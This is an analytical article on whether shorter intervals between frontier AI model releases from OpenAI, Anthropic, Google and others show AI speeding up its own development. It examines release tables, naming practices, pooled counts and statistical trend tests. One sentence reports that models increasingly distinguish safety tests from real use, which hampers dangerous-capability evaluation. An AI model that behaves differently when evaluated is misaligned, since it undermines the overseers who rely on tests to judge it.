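# Intervals between frontier AI model releases, 2023 to 2026, as evidence that AI is speeding up AI development

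## The claim that faster releases show AI speeding up its own development

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can hold conversations, write software and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. A few companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and others such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. In early 2023, many months could pass before a company replaced its leading model. The gaps between releases are now much shorter. By the count in Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026), Anthropic's averaged 116 days in 2024 and 29 days in 2026 up to mid-July.

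Some observers think AI is part of the reason for faster releases. Labs use their own models to write code, run experiments and do other work on the next models. If that help is large, each model should shorten the wait for the next. Public release dates would then be indirect evidence about work that labs keep private.

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Three days later, in *An AI Breakthrough that Will Go Down in History* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen called the date historic because AI had done much of the programming behind both models. (He disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) As evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, he cited the interval between releases of Codex, OpenAI's line of programming models. GPT-5.3-Codex, which he called much more powerful than its predecessor, came 49 days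 after the previous release on 18 December 2025, whereas gaps of six months or even a year had been frequent. He also posted this part of the argument on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Recursive self-improvement from AI models*.

Cowen extrapolated that at that rate OpenAI could easily manage four major updates in a year. Each model would also help more with the next, so by late that year updates might come monthly, and the pace of improvement might end up five to ten times higher. But he expected limits on the speed, because AI systems still need human guidance to improve themselves. Lawyers may have to approve a release, and somebody has to draw up a marketing plan. Data pipelines, product integration and safety testing cause further delays, and the cost of energy and computing power is a growing problem.

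Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, came closer to proposing a test. In a post on X on 19 June, Mollick (2026) reasoned that if AI can improve itself even in a very limited way, new models, products and harnesses (the software around a model that lets it use tools and act) should come out more often. Mollick saw this happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI, and not at laboratories that had seemed to be catching up the year before.

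The comparison makes Mollick's version stronger than a bare remark that releases have sped up. If every laboratory had sped up alike, a cause common to the whole industry, such as better chips, could explain it. A difference between laboratories needs a cause that also differs between them, and AI assistance is one candidate among several. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), which tries to check Mollick's remark against launch dates, warns that faster releases would also fit more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often. Mollick's sentence also reasons from self-improvement to faster shipping. Treating faster shipping as evidence of self-improvement reverses that reasoning, which works only to the extent that the other causes are less likely to produce the same pattern.

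Neither version requires AI to build its successor unaided. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." Cowen used the phrase more loosely, for a process that people still guide. As SwiftAlerts points out, a model does not change itself between versions. The company's engineers use the current model to write training and testing software for the next one. OpenAI's wording can blur this distinction. Its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described the model as "instrumental in creating itself" because staff had used early versions to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) dismissed the "Codex built itself" headlines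 that followed as an overstatement.

### How a model is made and reaches the public

Making a model takes several kinds of work, and AI assistance may not speed them all up equally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of these steps but notes that they often overlap in practice.

Developers first collect and clean the data. They then begin pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Roughly, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that later predictions are slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant. Better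 code can make a pretraining run more efficient or stop it from crashing, but the run still needs a great deal of computation, and how long that takes depends heavily on how many chips the laboratory has.

Post-training turns the base model into something people want to use. It consists largely of reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts at tasks. Sometimes the reward reflects what human judges prefer. For mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right. Bengio and colleagues describe this stage as needing moderate computing power and a lot of labour, although artificially generated data is reducing the labour. A laboratory can also improve a product by post-training the same base model again, without repeating pretraining. Many improvements reach the public as point releases, which are numbered as updates within a generation, such as GPT-5.2 or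 Claude Opus 4.6. Readers cannot tell from the number alone whether the base model is new.

Developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications. Before launch, they also test for dangerous abilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, this has become harder to do reliably because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Meanwhile, engineers build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

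The last step is release, when the company opens the model to customers through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. The company may already have been using the model internally for some time. A major release, the public launch of a laboratory's new leading model, is therefore the only event in the sequence that outsiders can reliably date.

### Three meanings of "faster"

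The statement that AI development is getting faster may mean any of three things, and the claim about releases depends on switching between these meanings.

Release cadence is the number of major releases per unit of time. The release interval is the inverse measure, the number of days between one major release and the next. Both are easy to compute once someone has set a rule for what counts as major.

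The development cycle is the time from starting work on a model to finishing it, whether or not the company ever releases it. It can be much longer than the release interval, because a laboratory can start one model before it finishes another. If every model takes 360 days, a laboratory that works on one at a time finishes one every 360 days. A laboratory with three teams that start 120 days apart finishes one every 120 days, though each model still takes 360. Cowen's example is somewhat similar. The two Codex releases were 49 days apart, but OpenAI attributed the rapid improvement in Codex to research projects "spanning months or years", which Codex was now accelerating.

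The pace of progress is the capability gained per unit of time, which equals the average gain per release multiplied by the number of releases in that time. A laboratory that gains 12 points a year on some scale of ability can deliver them in one launch or in four launches of 3 points each, and its pace is the same either way. For this reason, Segreto calls release frequency by itself "marketing noise" and looks for a shrinking gap between releases combined with a steady gain per release.

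Cowen's projection treats more frequent releases as faster improvement. Going from a release every six months or a year to one every month would make releases six to twelve times as frequent, which is close to the five- to tenfold rise he suggested for the pace of improvement. The pace of improvement would rise as much as the frequency of releases only if each monthly update were as big a step as the yearly or half-yearly ones used to be.

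### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the inference from release dates to AI assistance needs five premises.

1. Major releases have come closer together.
2. Closer releases mean shorter development cycles.
3. Release dates track the dates on which models are finished.
4. The pace of progress has risen, and not only the number of releases.
5. AI assistance caused the rise.

Naming practices can undermine Premise 1 even if the release dates are accurate. A company decides which improvements get a new name and number. If it now announces as a new model what it would once have released quietly under the old name, the interval shrinks although the work is the same. An analyst who pools releases from several laboratories will also see the interval shrink whenever another company starts releasing models. Segreto observes that eight companies each releasing a model every month or two make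 a combined stream that looks daily, though no single company releases nearly that often.

Two of the rival causes can shorten the intervals between releases without shortening development cycles. One is updating an existing base model. An update that needs only more post-training can follow quickly on the last release, while the full cycle, from a fresh pretraining run to a finished product, takes as long as before. The other is developing several models at once, as in the example of the three teams.

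Commercial and safety decisions about timing cast doubt on premise 3. A company may hurry a launch to answer a competitor, or hold a finished model back until it has better safeguards. The legal approvals and marketing plans on Cowen's list also take up time after the technical work is largely done. Even the launch date can be debatable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, but says in a footnote that the gap might be three months if measured to the full release.

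Delays between finishing a model and launching it distort launch intervals only when the delays change. The interval between two launches equals the interval between the two finishing dates plus the difference between the two delays. A laboratory that finishes a model every 100 days and always waits 40 days before launch will launch every 100 days, so its launch intervals will match its development intervals. If it cuts the wait to 10 days for one model, that model's interval drops to 70 days with no change in development. Such effects mostly cancel over a long run of releases, because a laboratory can cut the same delay only once. Unreleased models are a separate problem because they don't appear in the launch record.

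Point releases are also a problem for premise 4. If laboratories have begun to ship smaller updates, releases can become more frequent without progress speeding up. Segreto suspects that intervals have shortened recently in part because laboratories stopped saving everything for an annual flagship. A company can make that change only once, so any further shortening would need another cause.

Even if capability has been growing faster, AI assistance may not be the cause. Larger budgets could also explain it, because they buy more chips, more staff and bigger training runs. They also pay for the parallel teams that undermine premise 2. Todd wrote that the short gaps between Anthropic's releases felt like an acceleration, then checked that impression against benchmark results, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power. Todd's possible explanations for Mythos included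 chance and an unusually large increase in training computation that Anthropic could not keep repeating. An acceleration caused by such an increase would look the same on a launch calendar as one caused by AI assistance.

The last two premises can be tested without any release dates. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's document on managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for AI speeding up research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must be plausibly attributable to AI doing research work rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs. Neither condition includes how often the company launches a product. A laboratory could meet both while its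 launches stayed far apart, for instance by holding models back or saving up gains for larger releases. AI assistance could also be substantial without speeding up progress, if it were making up for harder research or slower growth in computing power.

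## How far apart major releases have been, and how names change the count

Premise 1 is that major releases have come closer together. How much closer depends on which models an analyst counts. Between 1 September and 9 November 2026, Anthropic launched five models: Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. They came out 17 days apart on average. If an analyst counts only Fable, Anthropic's top line, the interval is 69 days.

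### Dates of major releases under one rule

The table below includes a model if the laboratory launched it to ordinary customers under a new name or number and described it as its strongest general-purpose model or new flagship. It excludes smaller and cheaper models, models for programming only, models open only to invited users, and updates that kept the old name. A preview and the finished version count as one release, on the date of the preview.

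This count excludes Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic opened it only to invited organisations, on 7 April 2026. Including it would split the 70 days between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 into intervals of 61 and 9 days. The count also excludes GPT-5.3-Codex, the later model in Cowen's 49-day example, because OpenAI built it for programming. Claude Opus 5 is harder to place. The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price* reported that it matched or beat Fable 5 on most coding and office-work benchmarks. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model described it as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, so the rule excludes it.

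From September 2024 until GPT-5, OpenAI sold both the GPT chat models and the o-series, which reasons at length before answering. The table counts the leading launches of both lines, so OpenAI's intervals in that period are shorter than the intervals within either line.

Most of the OpenAI and Anthropic dates come from the companies' developer logs, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which goes back to October 2023, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), which begin in May 2024. Dates in these logs can be later than the public launch. GPT-5.3-Codex reached OpenAI's developer platform on 24 February 2026, 19 days after its launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس* (2026), the Urdu edition of its ChatGPT release notes, dates GPT-5.5's arrival in ChatGPT to 23 April, one day before the date in the developer log. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and the developer log both give 9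 July for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 has several possible dates. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the release on 3 September. According to its launch page, OpenAI opened the model to selected organisations that day and promised it to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users within days. The GPT-6 name reached ChatGPT's ordinary chat tab only on 7 October, with the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The table uses 3 September. The 17 November date for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it the company's "new frontier model". Segreto dates both GPT-4 and the first Claude to 14 March 2023. A dagger marks models that the two logs don't cover, which are dated by when the companies announced them.

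Each company's column reads downwards on its own. "Days" is the release interval since that company's previous entry.

| OpenAI | Days | Anthropic | Days | Google | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 Mar 2023 | – | Claude 1, 14 Mar 2023 | – | PaLM 2, 10 May 2023† | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 6 Nov 2023 | 237 | Claude 2, 11 Jul 2023† | 119 | Gemini 1.0, 6 Dec 2023† | 210 |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 189 | Claude 2.1, 21 Nov 2023† | 133 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 Feb 2024† | 71 |
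| o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 | 122 | Claude 3 Opus, 4 Mar 2024† | 104 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 Dec 2024† | 300 |
| GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | 168 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 Jun 2024 | 108 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar 2025† | 104 |
| o3, 16 Apr 2025 | 48 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | 249 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025† | 238 |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 87 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026† | 93 |
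| GPT-5.1, 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug 2025 | 75 | | |
| GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 | 55 | | |
| GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026 | 84 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | 56 | | |
| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | | |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 42 | | |
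| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov 2026 | 75 | Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | 12 | | |
| | | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 Sep 2026 | 84 | | |
| | | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 Nov 2026 | 69 | | |

Google's column stops in February 2026, although Google kept launching models. SwiftAlerts lists Gemini 3.5 as out by June, but it counts by quarter and gives no exact date. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) dates Gemini 3.8 Flash to the first days of September. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026), a Japanese weekly news roundup, dates Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen to the week of 9 to 15 November and places both in the price range below the top models. None of the autumn models is clearly Google's new leader under the rule. The column therefore can't show whether Google sped up during 2026.

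The next table gives the median interval for each year, with the number of intervals in brackets. Each interval is counted in the year it ended.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 237 (1) | 126 (2) | 210 (1) |
| 2024 | 155.5 (2) | 106 (2) | 185.5 (2) |
| 2025 | 98 (5) | 75 (5) | 171 (2) |
| 2026 | 75 (5) | 69.5 (6) | 93 (1) |

So premise 1 is true of OpenAI and Anthropic over the whole period. OpenAI's median interval in 2026 is about a third of its single interval in 2023, and Anthropic's is a little over half its 2023 median. Most of the shortening happened before 2026. Anthropic's median barely changed between 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's fell from 98 to 75 days, but its five intervals in 2025 ranged from 28 to 168 days, so the median could easily have been different. Dropping GPT-4.5, which OpenAI launched as a research preview, would raise the 2025 median to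 105.5 days.

In 2026 both companies launched a new leading model about every two to two and a half months. This pace partly tests Cowen's forecast that OpenAI would make four major updates in the year, and perhaps monthly ones by its end. OpenAI made five major releases by the rule above, and the last two were 75 days apart. But it also released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, all in Codex. Counting those, OpenAI launched models on five dates in 75 days, about 19 days apart. Cowen's forecast of monthly updates was therefore wrong if only major releases count, but it came true early if the other releases count too.

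### The published counts

The investment firm ARK Invest, which sells funds that hold shares in AI companies, published median intervals for the same three laboratories, using data to 28 April 2026. In its data, OpenAI's median fell from 170.5 days in 2023 to 49 in 2026. Anthropic's four yearly medians were 126, 168, 75 and 71.5 days, and Google's were 210, 105, 67.5 and 93.

Several of these numbers can be reproduced exactly from launch dates, which shows which releases ARK probably counted. OpenAI's 170.5 days is the median of the 104 days from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 to GPT-4 and the 237 days from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. The 49 days is the median of three intervals, 56 days from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex, 28 from there to GPT-5.4 and 49 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Including GPT-5.3-Codex made OpenAI look faster, since the median for the same months is 66.5 days without it. Even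 with it, the median for 2026 up to mid-November rises to 56 days, because the later intervals were longer.

Anthropic's figure of 168 days for 2024, which makes releases appear to slow and then speed up sharply, is probably a mistake. It matches the median of 104 and 232 days. The 232-day interval runs from Claude 3 to the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 22 October 2024, leaving out the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 20 June. Including both versions gives intervals of 104, 108 and 124 days, with a median of 108. Google's figures for 2023 and 2026 each match a single interval, from PaLM 2 to Gemini 1.0 and from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its apparent slowdown from 67.5 to 93 days depends on one launch date.

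SwiftAlerts counted 13 releases by Anthropic, 11 by OpenAI, 8 by Google, 7 by Meta and 5 by DeepSeek from the first quarter of 2023 to June 2026. To look for acceleration, it counted releases in the latest four quarters. By mid-2026 that count was 6 for Anthropic, 5 for OpenAI, 4 for Google, 2 for DeepSeek and none for Meta. Anthropic was therefore releasing a model about every 61 days and OpenAI every 73, close to the 2026 medians in the table above. Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled over the period and OpenAI's had more than doubled.

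The list's stated rule was to leave out point releases, to avoid rewarding companies for inflating their version numbers. But the list includes GPT-5.5 and every Claude model up to Opus 4.8. Without point releases, it would omit most of what either OpenAI or Anthropic launched in the first half of 2026.

Segreto's count is broader, covering 67 models from seven laboratories between March 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI's average interval fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55 to 29 days over the same years, and all three averages match the launch dates. The 29-day figure is the average gap between six models launched from 5 February to 30 June 2026: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5. Two of them belong to the cheaper Sonnet line.

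The calculation also seems to use only intervals that begin and end in the same year, which excludes the 73 days between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Including that interval raises the 2026 average from 29 to 36 days. The effect is largest for an unfinished year, which has few other intervals to balance a long one at the start.

The broadest count is in Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which covers 223 language models from ten laboratories. The report, which software compiled from public release lists, carries a warning about extraction errors. A new model appeared on average every 17.4 days in 2023, every 6.6 days in 2024 and every 4.3 days in 2025. OpenAI alone accounts for 63 of the models, so the list evidently includes many minor versions.

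Even under this generous counting rule, growth has slowed. The count more than doubled from 21 in 2023 to 55 in 2024, then rose by about half to 84 in 2025. There were 55 releases up to 31 July 2026, a pace that would give roughly 94 for the full year, or about 12 per cent more than in 2025.

Keenable also reports a stricter measure that depends little on how companies name their models. It counts only the 27 models that took the outright lead on one combined benchmark index when they were released. The average of the five most recent gaps between these models was 147.2 days at the end of 2024, 15.8 days at the end of 2025 and 28.2 days in July 2026. This measure still combines all the laboratories, so the average gap will shrink when several of them compete closely for the lead, even if each releases models no faster than before.

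### Why pooled intervals mislead

Suppose two laboratories each release a model every 60 days. In 360 days each makes six releases, twelve in all, so the combined stream averages one release every 30 days. Nobody has become any faster. In general the release rates add up, so the pooled interval G follows from the separate intervals g₁, g₂ and so on:

1/G = 1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + …

Adding a third laboratory with the same 60-day rhythm brings G down to 20 days, and a sixth brings it to 10.

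On 22 September 2026, an animated chart spread on X showing that a large model had come out every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) that the chart covered OpenAI and Anthropic together. The outlet's own count for 2026 up to that day was eight flagships from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in 265 days. That is one every 19 days for the pair, but one every 33 days for Anthropic and every 44 for OpenAI. 新智元 then added at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese developers and got a new flagship every six days.

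Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, reposted the chart and predicted that at this rate there would be a new model every day by early the next year. Segreto made the same kind of projection and found that the industry as a whole would reach daily releases around 2030, Anthropic alone around 2031 and OpenAI around 2033. Google would reach them in 2029 on the trend from its fastest year, but never on the trend from 2026, when its average interval widened.

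When the set of companies stays the same, pooling their releases makes the interval too short at both the start and the end of the period, but the ratio between the two can still be right. OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing models in 2023, so new entrants can't explain the chart's fall from 73 to 18 days. The rule for counting releases explains part of it. Under the stricter rule used for the table above, the pair averaged one major release every 84 days in 2023 and one every 31 days in 2026, so the interval shrank by a factor of 2.7, compared with 4 in the chart. By 22 September, the chart's method had counted 14 models in 2026, and the stricter rule had counted nine.

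Pooling releases from different companies also exaggerates bunching. The CODEW headlined its report on early September "Four AI Models in 72 Hours", counting Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. But Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and GPT-6 Astra came 56 days after GPT-5.6.

### The Claude Opus line and the gap that is still open

Looking at one product line avoids most of these problems, since there is no need to decide which line is in the lead. Anthropic's Opus line has the longest recent run. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The intervals are 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, averaging 60.4.

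The recent intervals between Opus releases are much shorter than the earlier ones. Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4 were 444 days apart, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were 75 days apart, and Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 were 111 days apart. But the trend within the recent run is weak, since the intervals shortened until Opus 4.8 and then lengthened a little.

By 6 December 2026, Opus 5.5 had gone 75 days without a successor. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), covering the week that ended that day, included no new flagship from any company among its nine items. Leaving this unfinished interval out would bias the average downwards, because long intervals are more likely than short ones to be unfinished when the analyst stops counting. Entering it as 75 days would understate its final length, which is known only to be at least 75 days.

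From shortest to longest, the six intervals are 42, 57, 60, 70, 73 and at least 75 days. The median is 65 days, midway between 60 and 70, however long the last interval, which is still open, turns out to be. Without the open interval, the median is 60 days.

The usual way to estimate the average interval is to divide all the waiting time, including the current unfinished wait, by the number of releases that ended a wait. For the Opus line, that is 302 days plus 75, divided by five, or 75.4 days. This method assumes that a release is equally likely on any day, no matter how long ago the last one was. Companies release models more regularly than that, so the true average is probably below 75 days but above 60, the average of the finished waits alone.

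Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 during the 75-day open interval for Opus, so that interval doesn't mean the company has slowed down overall. Opus also stopped being Anthropic's top line in June 2026, and a company with four lines may let one wait while it works on another. For the major releases in the first table, the open intervals on 6 December were 19 days for OpenAI and 27 for Anthropic, too short to matter.

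### A statistical test for a trend

With so few releases, a run of short intervals could be luck. The Laplace trend test, which engineers use to judge whether a machine is breaking down more often, gives a way to check. Start the clock at one release and stop it at the end of the observation period, T days later. Note the time of each of the n later releases, in days from the start. If the underlying rate is constant, those times should be scattered evenly over the period, so their average should be near T/2. If releases are speeding up, they crowd towards the end and the average is higher. The test statistic measures how much higher:

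U = (mean event time − T/2) / (T·√(1/(12n)))

The denominator is how far the average would typically fall from T/2 by chance. If the rate is constant, U roughly follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.64 about one time in twenty.

For OpenAI, the period runs from the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to 6 December 2026, so T is 1,363 days. The 13 later major releases fall on days 237, 426, 548, 716, 764, 877, 975, 1,003, 1,087, 1,136, 1,213, 1,269 and 1,344. Their average is 891.9, which is 210.4 days later than the midpoint of 681.5. Dividing 210.4 by 1,363 × √(1/156), or 109.1, gives a U of 1.93. If the release rate were constant, U would be that high less than 3 per cent of the time.

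The formula understates the evidence for a trend here because it assumes that releases fall at random, so that two could easily come on consecutive days, whereas companies space their launches out. A standard correction, the Lewis–Robinson test, divides U by the ratio of the intervals' standard deviation to their mean. For OpenAI that ratio is 0.60 and the corrected value is 3.2, so the long-run shortening is very unlikely to be luck. For Anthropic, U is 1.6 before the correction and 2.6 after it.

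The result changes if the count starts with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI made seven major releases in the following 486 days, and U is only 0.5, or 1.4 after correction. Seven releases are too few to rule out a modest acceleration, but OpenAI's release dates alone don't show a clear speed-up in these 16 months, when AI programming assistance became widely discussed as a cause of faster development.

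### How names change the count

These intervals take the companies' names at face value. A company has at least three ways to release an improved version of a model it already sells, and only one of them reliably gets the new version onto a list of releases.

A company can mark an updated model by adding a date to its name. OpenAI's GPT-4-0613 was an updated GPT-4, and the digits stand for 13 June 2023. OpenAI added two later versions of GPT-4o in this way in 2024, dated 6 August and 20 November, and DeepSeek did the same with DeepSeek-V3-0324 in March 2025. Developers who follow the technical documentation notice such versions, but almost nobody counts them as new models.

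A company can also update a model without changing its name. On 22 October 2024 Anthropic announced that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "just got an upgrade", so two different models had the same name. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol but left the version in its Work and Codex products unchanged. Developers can also call an OpenAI model named "chat-latest", which always points to the current ChatGPT model. According to the developer log, OpenAI introduced it on 5 May 2026 and changed the model behind it on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August.

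A company can also give an updated model a new number. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.1 as "an incremental update" to Opus 4, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was a new version within the GPT-5 family. New version numbers have since come closer together. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol seven days after GPT-6 Sol. In March 2026, OpenAI's everyday chat model, GPT-5.3 Instant, reached developers two days before GPT-5.4.

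The October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the same name, and the table above does not count it as a release. The table therefore shows 249 days between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the longest interval in Anthropic's column. Counting the update splits that interval into 124 and 125 days. Anthropic's average interval for 2025 then falls from 104 days to 80, and the apparent acceleration from 2025 to 2026 shrinks.

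OpenAI's releases allow a fuller recount, since its log also lists many of the updates that got no new name. A strict rule that counts only new whole numbers leaves GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6. GPT-5 came 877 days after GPT-4, and GPT-6 came 392 days after GPT-5, which 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* described as just over a year. Segreto counts 29 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, about the same as from GPT-4 to GPT-5. So under the strict rule the interval did not shorten until 2025, and then it more than halved. But that is one short interval, and it depends on which model OpenAI chose to call GPT-6.

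A loose rule counts every new version of the leading model, whatever OpenAI called it. This adds seven releases to the 14 in the table:

- GPT-4-0613 in June 2023
- the updated GPT-4 Turbo preview of 25 January 2024
- GPT-4 Turbo with Vision on 9 April 2024
- the two later versions of GPT-4o
- the finished o1 on 17 December 2024
- the updated GPT-5.6 Sol of August 2026, which the log's entry for 6 August appears to describe

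Six of the seven come from 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI seldom gave such updates a number of their own.

| Rule for OpenAI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | U since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: every new version of the leading model | 118.5 | 69 | 72 | 62 | 1.0 |
| Middle: new name or number, as in the first table | 237 | 155.5 | 98 | 75 | 1.9 |
| Strict: new whole number only | – | – | 877 | 392 | – |

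The figures are median intervals in days, and each strict figure is a single interval. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI's median interval roughly halved under the middle rule but fell by only a tenth under the loose rule, from 69 to 62 days. The difference between the rules is smaller when measured from 2023, with a fall of 48 per cent under the loose rule and 68 per cent under the middle rule, but most of the loose-rule fall came between 2023 and 2024 and depends on two intervals in 2023. The trend test also shows a weaker speed-up, with U dropping to 1.0, or 2.1 after the Lewis–Robinson correction, for the 20 releases after GPT-4. Most of the apparent speed-up in OpenAI's model names after 2024 therefore comes from the company numbering updates that it would earlier have dated or left unnamed.

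The loose rule also has a weakness, because it gives every update the same weight. GPT-5.5 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o each count as one release. If the numbered updates of 2026 were bigger steps than the dated updates of 2024, the loose count understates how much OpenAI's work sped up.

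## New base models and updates to existing ones

Premise 2, that closer releases mean shorter development cycles, holds only if each release comes from a full cycle, from a new pretraining run to a finished product. Many releases instead update a base model the laboratory already had.

### What a laboratory redoes and what it keeps

To build a new base model, engineers first gather text, code and other material, filter out junk and duplicates, and decide how much of each kind to include. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) counts choosing the share of code among the "fairly boring work" that may bring further gains. Researchers also choose an architecture, which fixes how many adjustable numbers (parameters) the model has and how it connects them. Testing every idea at full size would cost too much, so they train many small models and extrapolate.

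Then comes the long run. Its length is a matter of division:

run time = total calculations ÷ (number of chips × useful calculations per chip per second)

A training run of 10²⁶ calculations takes 29 days on 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, or 58 days on half as many chips. Several American laws use 10²⁶ calculations to define a frontier model. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer calculations than that, often far fewer. So the training run for a new base model need not last many months, and preparing for it may take longer than the run itself.

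After the pretraining run, post-training starts again, because the skills the old model learned through reinforcement learning are stored in its weights. But the laboratory keeps its practice tasks, grading software and safety tests. It may have to rework the software that runs the model for customers, especially if the new model is larger. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), running GPT-5.5 as fast as GPT-5.4 "required rethinking inference as an integrated system".

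Updating an existing base model skips the data collection, architecture design and long pretraining run that a new one needs. DeepSeek reports that pretraining DeepSeek-V3 used 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 Nvidia chips. It then turned the same base into R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o-series, using 147,000 chip-hours, about an eighteenth as much. The two main reinforcement learning runs took 198 and 80 hours on 512 chips, less than twelve days in total.

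Those figures leave out the research behind the final runs. R1 came out 25 days after V3, but DeepSeek had already previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, a month before V3. A laboratory can release an update within weeks once it has the method, but developing the method may have taken much longer. A failed update also loses less computing time, because the team can go back to the base model and try again, whereas a failed pretraining run can waste weeks on the laboratory's largest cluster of chips.

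### DeepSeek and Google

DeepSeek's reports and release notes state what each of its models started from. The tokens in the table are words or pieces of words, the units in which models read text.

| Model | Launched | Days since previous | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | – | New base, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 25 | V3 base |
| V3-0324 | 24 Mar 2025 | 63 | V3 base |
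| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 65 | V3 base |
| V3.1 | 21 Aug 2025 | 85 | V3 base plus about 840 billion tokens of further pretraining |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 Sep 2025 | 32 | V3.1 |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 Sep 2025 | 7 | V3.1-Terminus base plus about 946 billion tokens of further pretraining |
| V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 63 | Design of V3.2-Exp, with more reinforcement learning |
| V4 | 24 Apr 2026 | 144 | New base, pretrained on more than 32 trillion tokens |

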